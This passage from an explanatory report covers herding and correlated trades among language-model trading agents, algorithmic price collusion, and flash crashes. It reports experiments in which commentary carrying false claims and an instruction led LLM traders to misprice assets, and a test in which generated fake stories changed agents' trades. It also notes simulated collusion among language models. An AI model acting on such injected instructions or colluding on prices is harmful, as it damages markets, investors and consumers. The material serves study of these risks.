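where N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's order and ρ is the average correlation between two traders. The first term shrinks as traders join and the second does not. With 10,000 independent traders, the average order in the example would have a standard deviation of 0.01 units. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be 0.55, almost the same as with 100 traders.

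To measure the correlation between models' orders, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's orders that the gap between price and value explained, then compared what was left. A component shared across the models accounted for roughly half of the remaining variance, which implies an average correlation of a little under 0.5. More capable models agreed more. Two models from the same company were not detectably more alike than two from different companies.

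That correlation probably overstates how alike individual orders would be, because the researchers averaged five answers per scenario, which removes much of the randomness that would make real orders differ. Some of the agreement may also be sensible, since two models may both be right to buy after a favourable analyst view. The finding about companies is weak evidence that buying models from different suppliers wouldn't help, because only a few of the 21 pairs could have come from the same company.

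Models can also share investment preferences. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, describes a study in which most models preferred technology stocks, large companies and contrarian bets, and kept their first judgement even as contrary evidence built up. Agents with the same preferences could end up holding the same shares before any news arrives.

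### Accurate and false information in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues next tested how this agreement affects prices. Their market mixed copies of one language model with noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The agents saw the price and a noisy estimate of the value.

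As the share of language-model traders rose, the price followed the true value more closely. With no noise traders, the average error was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but had the largest error because it traded least for each unit of mispricing. Agreement among the agents helps when they all have a good estimate of the value, because they all push the price toward it. But noise traders trade at random, which makes them an easy benchmark to beat, and the experiment does not compare the agents with human professionals.

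In the next experiment, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version, the commentary was generic and mixed in direction. The models still beat the noise traders, and every order they placed moved the price towards the true value. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure.

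If the true value has just risen to 120 while the price is still 100, an agent that takes a quarter off the estimate arrives at 90 and sells when it should buy. More language-model traders now made the price less accurate. With only language-model traders in the market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. The share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

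This is good evidence that language-model traders can do serious damage when they all act on the same false claim, but weaker evidence about how readily a false claim alone would change their trades. The commentary included an instruction, and language models tend to follow instructions, so the instruction may explain part of the effect. The traders also had no source that contradicted the claim. Isolated fake news stories seem to work less reliably. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which software wrote false financial stories and revised them based on an agent's reactions, and 27% of the stories changed a trade.

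The experiment also doesn't show how much of the damage came from sharing. The agents shared their commentary in both versions, and only its content differed. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would have to give some agents overly pessimistic commentary and others overly optimistic commentary, so that the errors could cancel.

### Bubbles, rumours and prompts

Experiments with human traders have often produced bubbles, in which the price climbs far above the asset's value and then crashes. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) repeated one such experiment with language models. Each single-model market contained 20 copies of the model with identical prompts, according to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025). Prices mostly stayed near the asset's value, but GPT-3.5 inflated them without a clear crash,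 and Mistral and Grok 2 produced modest run-ups.

The copies agreed here too, but on the correct value. Hansen and Lee point out that these agents knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could calculate what the asset was worth. When twenty copies all calculate this correctly, their trading keeps the price steady. The result is weak evidence about shares whose value depends on guesses about the future.

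In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), all the traders in the market were language models. They chased rising prices and produced bubbles, although changing their prompts calmed the market. They also acted on their stated expectations more consistently than people do, which makes an error shared across their forecasts more dangerous because fewer agents would hesitate to trade on it.

Prompts can directly make agents behave alike. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market in which a short prompt made each agent a value investor, a trend follower or some other type. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Human traders would eventually give up a losing strategy, which limits how long they all make the same mistake. Lopez-Lira also warns that agents built on similar models might respond alike to the same market conditions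 and amplify instability.

In a later simulation, Lopez-Lira let nine agents post messages. Two were "influencers" who tried to manipulate the price, four were "herd followers", two were value investors and one was a contrarian. The share was worth $28 and started at that price. The influencers called it undervalued, the herd followers repeated the claim and bought, and the price reached $30.80, 10% above its value. The influencers then called the share overvalued, the herd followers adopted that view, and the price fell. The value investors had sold near the peak price.

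The agents in this market copied one another, but their prompts had made four of the nine susceptible to social influence. The five-round simulation shows that messages can coordinate such agents, but not that a language model would follow a crowd without being told to.

Even when prompted to herd, agents don't do so reliably. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, had 32 agents trade five US stocks using market data from 2024. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between trading on price patterns and trading on company accounts. Half of the agents were given a tendency to follow the majority in their prompts. With GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek, these agents moved towards the more popular style about as much as the others did. With Qwen, they did so significantly more (p = 0.04), but with four models tested, at least one result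 this strong would appear by chance about one time in six.

*TwinMarket* (2025) simulated up to 1,000 investors with access to news and a social network. According to Ren and colleagues, optimistic beliefs spread among the agents and became self-fulfilling, because agents who expected prices to rise bought, which pushed prices up. The simulation also reproduced features of real markets, such as calm periods followed by turbulent ones.

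A simulated market can produce a realistic price chart even if its agents behave unrealistically. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the investor profiles in TwinMarket and in a similar simulator, StockAgent. They kept the market fixed and made the profiles more cautious step by step, which should have reduced the size of the orders. In five of six cases, at least one step towards caution increased order size. For example, TwinMarket's value investors raised their average order from 0.9% to 3.7% of their wealth between the first profile and the third. A bubble in such a market may therefore come from the wording of the profiles rather than from anything that real investors would do.

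### Copying analysts

The clearest evidence that language models copy other people's opinions comes from a test without a market. *Fin-Bias* (2026) asked models to rate stocks after reading analysts' reports. A model might agree with the analyst because the report makes a good case, so the researchers also replaced the rating at the top of the report with a fake one. Models followed the fake rating 10% to 60% of the time, depending on the model.

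Access to the ratings made most models about as accurate as the analysts, who were right only about 33% of the time when judged against later stock returns. Most models scored between 32% and 34% when they could see the ratings. *Fin-Bias* reports a large drop in accuracy without the ratings, although several models without them did about one percentage point better than the analysts.

Many traders who follow the same analyst will trade alike without copying one another, so this is evidence of correlated trading rather than herding.

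### Why the results point in different directions

Models ignored other traders in the Federal Reserve experiment but deferred to other people in *Fin-Bias*. One explanation that fits both results is that language models give much more weight to a conclusion stated in their prompt, such as a signal that is right 70% of the time or an analyst's rating, than to one they would have to work out, such as what six earlier trades reveal about six hidden signals.

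If this is right, the design of an experiment largely determines whether its agents look independent. Hansen and Lee drew a separate signal for each informed trader, so following the signals led the agents to trade differently. If all the agents had received the same signal, following it would have made them trade almost identically. Language models that read the same news feed may be closer to this shared-signal case.

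The experiments also differ in whether traders' beliefs affect the price they are trying to predict. In the Federal Reserve experiment, an agent's profit depends on what the asset turns out to be worth, so the agent cannot gain by buying just because others will buy later. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) studied markets in which each model's decision affects the price that the others face next. According to Hansen and Lee's summary, the models' expectations were not strictly rational but varied less than people's do.

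A small example shows why feedback matters. Suppose that an asset is worth 100 and that optimism raises its price, so that

price = 100 + 0.95 × (average forecast − 100)

If every trader forecasts 120, the price is 119. The forecast is off by only 1, so the traders have little reason to correct it. In other markets, high forecasts can lower the price, as when farmers expect a good price and plant too much. With a minus sign in the formula, a forecast of 120 leads to a price of 81, and the traders discover their mistake at once. Independent errors do little harm in either market because they average out, but shared errors can last in the first kind, which financial markets often resemble.

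### Measuring herding among live agents

Economists' standard measure of herding in trading records was developed by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. It is the absolute gap between the share of active traders who bought a stock and the share expected from the market as a whole, minus the average gap that chance alone would produce. If 70 of 100 traders buy a stock when 50 would be expected, the gap is 0.20. Chance would produce an average gap of 0.04, so the score is 0.16. If four of five traders buy, the gap is 0.30, but chance would produce an average gap of 0.19, so the score is only 0.11.

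This herding measure does not distinguish copying from shared information. The 100 traders in the earlier example, whose orders had a correlation of 0.3, would score roughly 0.2 on average even if they never saw one another's trades. The measure has the same limitation for crowded trades among real funds. With language-model agents, however, a researcher can test for copying by giving an agent the same inputs again without the other traders' orders and checking whether its decision changes. The test would need many repetitions because the models do not always give the same answer twice.

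Agents already trade with real money. Ren and colleagues describe Alpha Arena, a public contest in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives and most lost money. None of the studies in their survey uses the Lakonishok measure or the correlation between agents' positions to test for herding in live trading by agents. The studies also don't record how agents at different firms trade in the same live market, where a supervisor would most need to know whether they buy and sell together.

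## Evidence from real markets on algorithmic pricing

Researchers studying real markets usually see only the prices, so they have to work out who uses pricing software and what prices would have been without it. In a simulation, they know which program sets each price and can make that program deviate.

The software in these studies also varies. Some firms run a fixed rule that reacts to rivals' public prices. Others may use programs that learn from their own results, though outsiders can seldom confirm this. In other cases, competitors give private data to the same vendor, whose program recommends prices to all of them. Such a vendor could coordinate its clients' prices even if no program learned to collude.

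### How many firms use AI to set prices

Firms rarely disclose how they set prices, so economists estimate the use of AI indirectly. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, searched US online job ads from 2010 to early 2024 for those that mentioned pricing and required AI skills. They found 24,461 such ads among about 2.7 million for pricing jobs. The share of pricing jobs requiring AI skills grew more than tenfold over the period, peaked at 1.5% in 2021 and rose in most industries. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to post these jobs.

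These firms also raised their markups more. In January 2026, the Kansas City Fed reported that a one-percentage-point rise in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs is associated with 0.3% more cumulative markup growth. This is a correlation, and successful firms may have more money to spend on AI. Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn what its customers will pay. The model contains no competitors, so higher markups among these firms don't necessarily mean weaker competition.

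The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* acknowledges that job advertisements are also an imperfect measure. A shop that subscribes to a pricing service may never advertise for an AI specialist, so the count probably misses many small users.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority within a minute. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it.

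The researchers therefore looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article with the same title. The researchers tracked four markers for each station: how often it changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. For each marker, they found the week with the clearest break. They counted a station as an adopter of algorithmic pricing if at least two markers broke within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

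Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as better management. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office might subsidise the software, but conditions at one station are unlikely to drive that decision. With this method, adoption raised margins (the retail price minus tax and the wholesale price) by about 15%. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues reported that a direct comparison showed almost no effect, so the result depends heavily on the method.

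The effect was much weaker at stations with no local competitor. This suggests that the software reduced competition, because better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices should help an isolated station too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted the software, and did not rise if only some did.

The 2021 draft gives more detail on postcodes with exactly two stations. When both adopted, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%. Only about 100 of the 1,300 postcodes had two adopters, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents. The increase also took time to appear:

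| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| More than a year | +3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

Assad and colleagues conclude that margins began to rise after about a year, and that the algorithms had learned to collude tacitly. The delay is evidence against one alternative explanation, that the software was bad at competing, because margins should then have started high and fallen as it improved. But some errors raise prices gradually. In the model by Baek and colleagues, firms that leave their rival out of their demand estimates raise prices step by step as data accumulate.

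The delay is also consistent with human learning. Frick notes that people in an earlier petrol study took a similar time to reach collusive prices, which is far less time than simulated Q-learning needs. Station managers could have learned to compete less, although software vendors say that most clients let the program run without intervening.

How stations reacted to each other provides more direct evidence. After both a station and its rival had adopted algorithmic pricing, the chance that the station responded to the rival's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. Stations did not become more likely to follow a price increase. A station gains little from undercutting a rival that matches every cut within minutes. However, these cuts were not made as part of an experiment, and a fall in wholesale prices could lead both stations to cut at about the same time. The researchers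 had also used faster reactions to identify adopters, so part of the increase may result from that method.

### The weakness of inferred adoption

Sources disagree about whether a2i Systems, a major pricing software vendor from Denmark, has operated in Germany. Harrington (2024) writes that German petrol stations widely adopted its software, and a German trade magazine reported in 2017 that the software was available there. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

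If the method mislabels stations at random, the true effect is probably larger than the estimate. It would be a more serious problem if some brands changed their pricing policy in 2017 for another reason, because their stations would look like adopters. Predicting a station's adoption from the rest of its brand would not help, since that prediction relies on the same breaks in pricing. If the new policy was to compete less aggressively, it would also raise margins only where there were competitors.

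The estimated effect has changed between versions of the study. A 2020 working paper listed under Assad put the rise in margins in two-station markets at 28%, and a version from a year later put it at 38%. In every version, margins did not rise when only one of the two stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

The study also can't show which program each station used. Two stations with the same vendor might be sharing information through it, while two with different vendors would have to coordinate without that help, and different algorithms often failed to coordinate in simulations. The data therefore support only the conclusion that when both stations in a small market switched to a faster style of pricing, margins rose, probably because competition weakened.

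### Repricing rules on Amazon

Pricing software on Amazon is easier to interpret because many sellers choose its rules from a menu. Several sellers often sell the same product on one page, and most sales go to the offer that Amazon features, usually the cheapest. A typical rule slightly undercuts the cheapest rival until the price reaches the seller's minimum. Some rules then raise the price back to a high level, which pricing companies call resetting.

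*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) found that repricing software at first lowered prices. Sellers that started using it cut their own prices by 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. But when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%.

Resetting works because an undercutting rule, though it looks competitive, follows a rival's price up as readily as down. Suppose two sellers offer the same item, and each undercuts the other by a cent down to a minimum of $21. Both soon reach $21 and stay there. If one then resets to $30, the other's rule raises its price to $29.99, which is now enough to be the cheapest. The two undercut each other back down to $21 and the cycle starts again, with an average price of about $25.50.

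In Musolff's model, the average price over such a cycle equals the monopoly price. But cycles were rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller that used repricing software.

The study compares prices before and after a seller changes its software, but sellers choose when to make the change. A seller might turn on a repricer when it wants to clear its stock and would have cut prices anyway, which could explain part of the initial fall. The evidence on resetting is stronger because a rule that raises prices regularly makes it easier to separate rivals' reactions from changes in demand.

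Resetting requires neither learning nor shared data. The Sling notes that Amazon repricers involve no obvious exchange of sensitive information, although some advertise that they "avoid price wars". Pricing companies designed resetting to get rivals to raise their prices, so it doesn't fit even the broad 2024 definition of algorithmic collusion, which covers only high prices that nobody designed the software to produce.

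Fixed pricing rules can also raise prices by accident. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) describes two Amazon sellers of the same book. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

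Brown and MacKay found that online retailers that changed their prices less often charged more for the same allergy medicines. They tracked the five largest online retailers in that category. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday morning. The daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

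A difference in speed can raise prices without collusion. Take the earlier example in which two firms have no costs and each sells 12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. Now suppose that firm A sets its price once a week and firm B can respond within an hour. B's most profitable reply is 3 + A's price/4, so B lowers its price by 0.25 for every 1 that A cuts. A knows this and expects to win fewer customers by cutting. Once A allows for B's reply, its sales are

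sales = 12 − 2 × A's price + (3 + A's price/4) = 15 − 1.75 × A's price

A's best price is now 4.29, and B replies with 4.07. Both earn more than before, with A earning 32.1 and B, the faster firm, earning 33.2. B chooses its reply because it is the most profitable price at that moment, not to punish A. A forced-deviation test would find only this ordinary response.

A has no reason to reprice as often as B, because it would earn slightly less if both set prices at the same time. In Brown and MacKay's model, firms that can choose how often to reprice also end up choosing different frequencies.

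Prices can rise further if the faster firm commits to a rule that isn't its best reply. If B's software always copies A's price, A's sales become 12 minus its own price, and A earns the most by charging 6, the monopoly price. B would then earn more by dropping to 4.50, so the price stays at 6 only if B keeps the rule. Brown and MacKay show that simple rules like this can support even the monopoly price without a threat of later punishment.

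In the model fitted to the allergy medicines, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market where all retailers set prices at the same time. The 5% is a model estimate, not a price change observed after a retailer bought faster software. With only five retailers, other differences could also explain why the slower ones charged more, such as higher costs or more loyal customers.

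This mechanism could also explain part of the German result, since fast responses at both stations might raise margins without collusion. Assad and colleagues tested one version of it by checking whether a station's margin rose when only its rival adopted algorithmic pricing, and found no significant change. That is evidence against the mechanism when one station is fast and the other slow, but the test doesn't cover two stations that both commit to fast responses.

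### Landlords that share a vendor

US apartment rents provide evidence on competitors that use the same vendor. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used press releases, industry surveys and social media profiles to find out which management companies used which software, rather than inferring it from prices. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used pricing software. Over 95% of those buildings used software from RealPage, which had bought its main competitor in 2017 and has since faced antitrust suits.

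The software made rents more responsive to the market. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it charged less than similar buildings and had fewer empty apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. Coordination alone would have raised rents in both periods, so it can't explain the recession result.

Adopters also charged more and had more vacancies in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software. The share of buildings with the competing software made no significant difference. This suggests coordination through a shared vendor, but rising costs across a neighbourhood could produce the same pattern.

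To separate these explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim asked what costs would explain the landlords' rents. According to their earlier estimates, quoted in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024), a typical building loses 4.8% of its demand if it alone raises its rent by 1%, but demand falls by only 1.9% if every building does so. A landlord maximising its own profit would therefore charge $1,500 only if an apartment cost it about $1,190 a month, while landlords acting together would charge that rent if the cost were about $720.

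Real costs should not vary with things that affect only the markup, so the test checks which set of implied costs comes closer to meeting this condition. For the period before the 2017 acquisition, it favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same software, but not between users of different software. For the merged company, the result was not statistically significant.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rent by an average of $25 a month per apartment in 2019, although their slides on the same research (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) give $53. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had estimated $70 a month, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The Council used Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates, so its figure does not independently confirm theirs.

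A PYMNTS article suggests why $25 is fairly low. When most buildings are nearly full, they have little room for tenants leaving a more expensive building nearby. Landlords therefore don't compete very hard for those tenants even without coordinating, so they gain less by coordinating.

Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that pooled data might also change rents without collusion, because landlords with better information about the market may choose different rents even if each maximises only its own profit. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and describe their results as "not forensic evidence of collusion". They show that rents fit joint profit maximisation better than independent pricing, but they do not show how the software produced those rents or whether it learned to do so.

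### Language models that set real prices

Language models could make automated pricing available to firms that can't afford specialist software. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes them as a cheap way for businesses to inform or automate their pricing, but doesn't estimate how many use them for this. It adds that the current reality of AI agents "may be modest".

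It is hard to tell from outside which kinds of firm use language models to set prices. Airlines have priced with algorithms for decades, so fares that change from hour to hour are not evidence that they use language models. A small shop owner could ask a chatbot for prices every morning without any competitor or researcher knowing.

The CMA cites "a few real-world, empirical studies" of algorithmic collusion, namely the German and Amazon research. For language models, it cites only simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, also describes collusion among language models as a laboratory finding.

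The field studies above can't fill this gap. The German data end in 2018 and the rental data in 2019, before language models could do this work. The job advertisement data run until 2024 but do not separate language models from other kinds of AI.

Newer data would not be enough without records of what each firm's agent was doing. In experiments, prices depended on which model the agent used, a sentence or two in its prompt, and whether it could see its rivals' prices. Firms publish none of this information. Developers also replace their models every few months, while German margins took about a year to rise clearly, so one year of prices could mix the effects of several models. The method used in Germany might also miss a firm's switch from older pricing software to a language model, because the firm may not change its prices any faster afterward.

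A marketplace or software vendor that knows which sellers use which model could run a much better test. It could give the agent to randomly chosen sellers, compare prices in markets where one competitor received it with prices in markets where several did, and then run forced-deviation tests on some of the agents.

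## Flash crashes and crowded trades in market records

A futures exchange records which account made each trade, so investigators of a financial crash can see far more than researchers who have only retail prices. The best records come from flash crashes, in which prices plunge and recover within minutes without news that could explain it. These records show how similar reactions can amplify a shock, but they are weak evidence of what learning agents would do, because the programs involved mostly followed fixed rules.

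### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account in a joint report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that report at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

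| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | The E-mini falls 5.12%, from 1,113 to 1,056 |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the number that morning; the exchange pauses trading |
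| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the fall |

Journalists identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which wanted to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. Its program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

High-frequency traders, who buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading on the three days before the crash and found 16 high-frequency traders. Together, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower intermediaries, which the researchers call market makers, never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than other long-term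 investors bought, far more than these two groups would hold.

Most of the difference went to traders who probably bought E-minis and sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon wanted to sell too. The CFTC-SEC report compared their trading to a game of hot potato. It found that in the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 contracts to their combined holdings.

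During the five-second pause, traders could place and cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then set a new opening price by auction, and buyers returned. Many individual shares kept falling, because buyers had withdrawn from those shares too. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 and at one cent at 2:49. In the 20 minutes from 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

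Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether high-frequency traders behaved differently during the crash. The second-by-second link between price changes and these traders' holdings was about the same during the fall as on the three days before, but the link for market makers changed. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) had concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

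Both findings can be true. A program that sells whenever it holds a few thousand contracts does little harm when there are plenty of buyers, but it adds to the fall when buyers are scarce. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped further. The trading records contain only completed trades, so they can't show whether these traders also cancelled orders to buy.

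### A seller that follows volume

A seller that targets a share of trading volume is usually trying to avoid moving the price, since heavy trading tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. The strategy fails if the extra volume comes from traders passing the seller's own contracts back and forth.

Suppose other investors trade 6,000 contracts a minute, close to the E-mini's average on the three days before the crash. A seller starts by selling 9% of that, or 540 contracts. Each contract sold then changes hands several times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it, which adds eight contracts to the volume, including the first sale.

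| Minute | Seller's sales | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 540 | 10,320 |
| 2 | 929 | 13,430 |
| 3 | 1,209 | 15,670 |
| 4 | 1,410 | 17,280 |
| Eventually | 1,929 | 21,430 |

The seller ends up selling more than three times as fast as it began, although no other investor has become keener to buy. Selling 75,000 contracts would take well over two hours at the first minute's pace but 39 minutes at the final pace.

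In this example, each contract sold leads to 0.09 × 8, or 0.72, more contracts sold in the next minute, so the pace levels off. If each contract sold added 12 to the volume instead of 8, it would lead to 1.08 more, and the selling would accelerate until the program finished or someone stopped it. Selling accelerates when each contract sold adds more than 1/0.09, or about 11, to the volume.

The real program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute until the pause. If it kept to its 9% target, total volume must have been about 29,000 contracts a minute, roughly five times the recent average. Other nervous investors were also selling that afternoon, so the loop explains only part of the increase. A limit on the price or on the number of contracts sold per minute would have stopped the loop.

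### How much one seller explains

Waddell & Reed argued that its order was too small to matter. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants also rejected the official explanation. But the program completed the order in about 20 minutes, so its share of the whole day's volume is a poor measure of its size.

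Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, calculated how far such a sale should move the price. By a common rule of thumb, selling 1% of a market lowers its price by 1%. The order was worth about 0.03% of the US stock market, so by this rule the price should have fallen by about 0.03%.

Kyle and Obizhaeva think this rule badly underestimates the effect in busy markets. They estimate that trading in the stock market as a whole runs about 225 times faster than in a typical share. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of a share's volume every day for 225 days. Using a formula fitted to about 400,000 orders for individual shares, they predict a fall of 0.61%, which is 20 times what the rule of thumb predicts but an eighth of the actual fall.

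The formula assumes that the seller trades at a normal pace. Two earlier orders of similar size had taken five and six hours, about 15 times as long as this one. If the temporary effect of a sale grows in proportion to its speed, as in another of their models, the predicted fall rises to about 9%, more than the market fell. The order could explain a small part of the crash or all of it, depending on how much the speed of selling affects the price.

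Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, present suggestive evidence that the crash became so severe because traders stopped buying in one market and selling in another, which left the seller to rely on buyers in the E-mini alone. One of the two explains in INSEAD Knowledge that the shares whose prices first differed between trading venues were also the first to crash. In this account, the seller added to the selling pressure but was also harmed by the breakdown between markets.

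Menkveld and Yueshen also had access to the seller's records, which settle one dispute about its trading program. Nanex, a market data company, had argued that the program only placed orders that waited for a buyer. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

In 2015, the US government blamed a second person, the London trader Navinder Sarao. It accused him of spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every change in the E-mini's visible orders, to the millisecond. Sell orders had built up in the hour before the crash, but far from the current price, where they normally have almost no effect on later prices. Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely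 that Sarao caused the crash, and find the CFTC-SEC account consistent with the data. They can't rule out that some programs reacted to those distant orders, because nobody outside the firms knows the programs' rules.

They also question why prices recovered. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the data feed started marking the trades as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. The pause may have ended the crash, or traders may have returned once they knew which prices were out of date.

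The official account seems right about the trigger but does not fully explain the size of the fall. Investors had sold similar amounts before without causing a crash. This time, the program sold unusually fast into a nervous market where other traders would hold only small positions.

### Treasuries, sterling and European shares

Later flash events had different triggers, and in one case nobody has found a trigger at all.

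| Market and date | Price move | What started it | What amplified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | The 10-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points and rebounded, all within 12 minutes | No clear cause | Banks and trading firms offered to trade much less |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Down about 9% against the dollar, with most of it soon regained | Heavy selling at a very quiet time of day | Automatic selling as the price fell, and dealers who stopped quoting |
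| European shares, 2 May 2022 | Sweden's main index down as much as 8%, then a quick recovery | A trader's typing error | Probably thin trading on a UK holiday |

Bond prices rise when yields fall, and in the 2014 event the price of the 10-year bond jumped by roughly 1.4% and then dropped back. The *Joint Staff Report* (2015), which the U.S. Treasury and four other US authorities prepared, lists many contributing conditions but no single cause. Weak retail sales figures came out at 8:30 a.m., but the sharpest move did not begin until 9:33.

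Before that, many leveraged funds had bet that interest rates would rise. As rates fell instead, the funds closed these bets, which pushed yields down further. The bets were a crowded trade, a position that many investors hold and may all need to leave at once. Traders' overall positions changed little during the 12 minutes, however, so crowding may help explain the rest of the day's fall in yields but not the sudden drop and rebound.

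Banks and high-speed trading firms withdrew in different ways. Banks quoted worse prices and, for a while, offered few or no bonds for sale in part of the market. The trading firms kept the spread between their buying and selling prices narrow but offered much smaller amounts, so much of their withdrawal would not have shown up in the spread alone. These firms accounted for most of the reduction in available orders and most of the aggressive buying and selling.

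Unlike in 2010, prices in the related markets stayed closely linked, and trading never stopped. Volume reached a record, although some of it involved no real change of ownership. Treasury & Risk (2015) reports that at the start of the swing, 14.9% of cash trades and 11.5% of futures trades in 10-year Treasuries had the same firm on both sides. Firms can trade with themselves by accident when they run several programs. Such trades also happened on other days, and the U.S. Treasury and the other authorities did not establish that the trades contributed to the swing. They would, however, make any seller that targets a share of volume sell faster.

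In January 2017, the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, published an analysis of the sterling crash that also found a combination of causes. The selling began just after midnight in London, when few dealers were active. The falling price then caused some of the later selling, much as rising volume had caused the 2010 program to sell more. Banks that had sold insurance against a weaker pound had to sell more pounds as the currency dropped, to limit their own losses. Other investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price reaches a chosen level.

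A trading pause may have made this crash worse. Many dealers based their sterling prices on Chicago futures, and when the exchange there paused trading, some stopped quoting prices in the main currency market, which stayed open.

The cause of the 2022 crash is the clearest of the three. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined Citigroup in 2024, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually over the rest of the day. Slow selling limited the damage, since the program had sold only $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it received, before the trader cancelled the order. The investigation concerned Citigroup's controls, so it is weak evidence of how other firms' programs reacted.

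### August 2007

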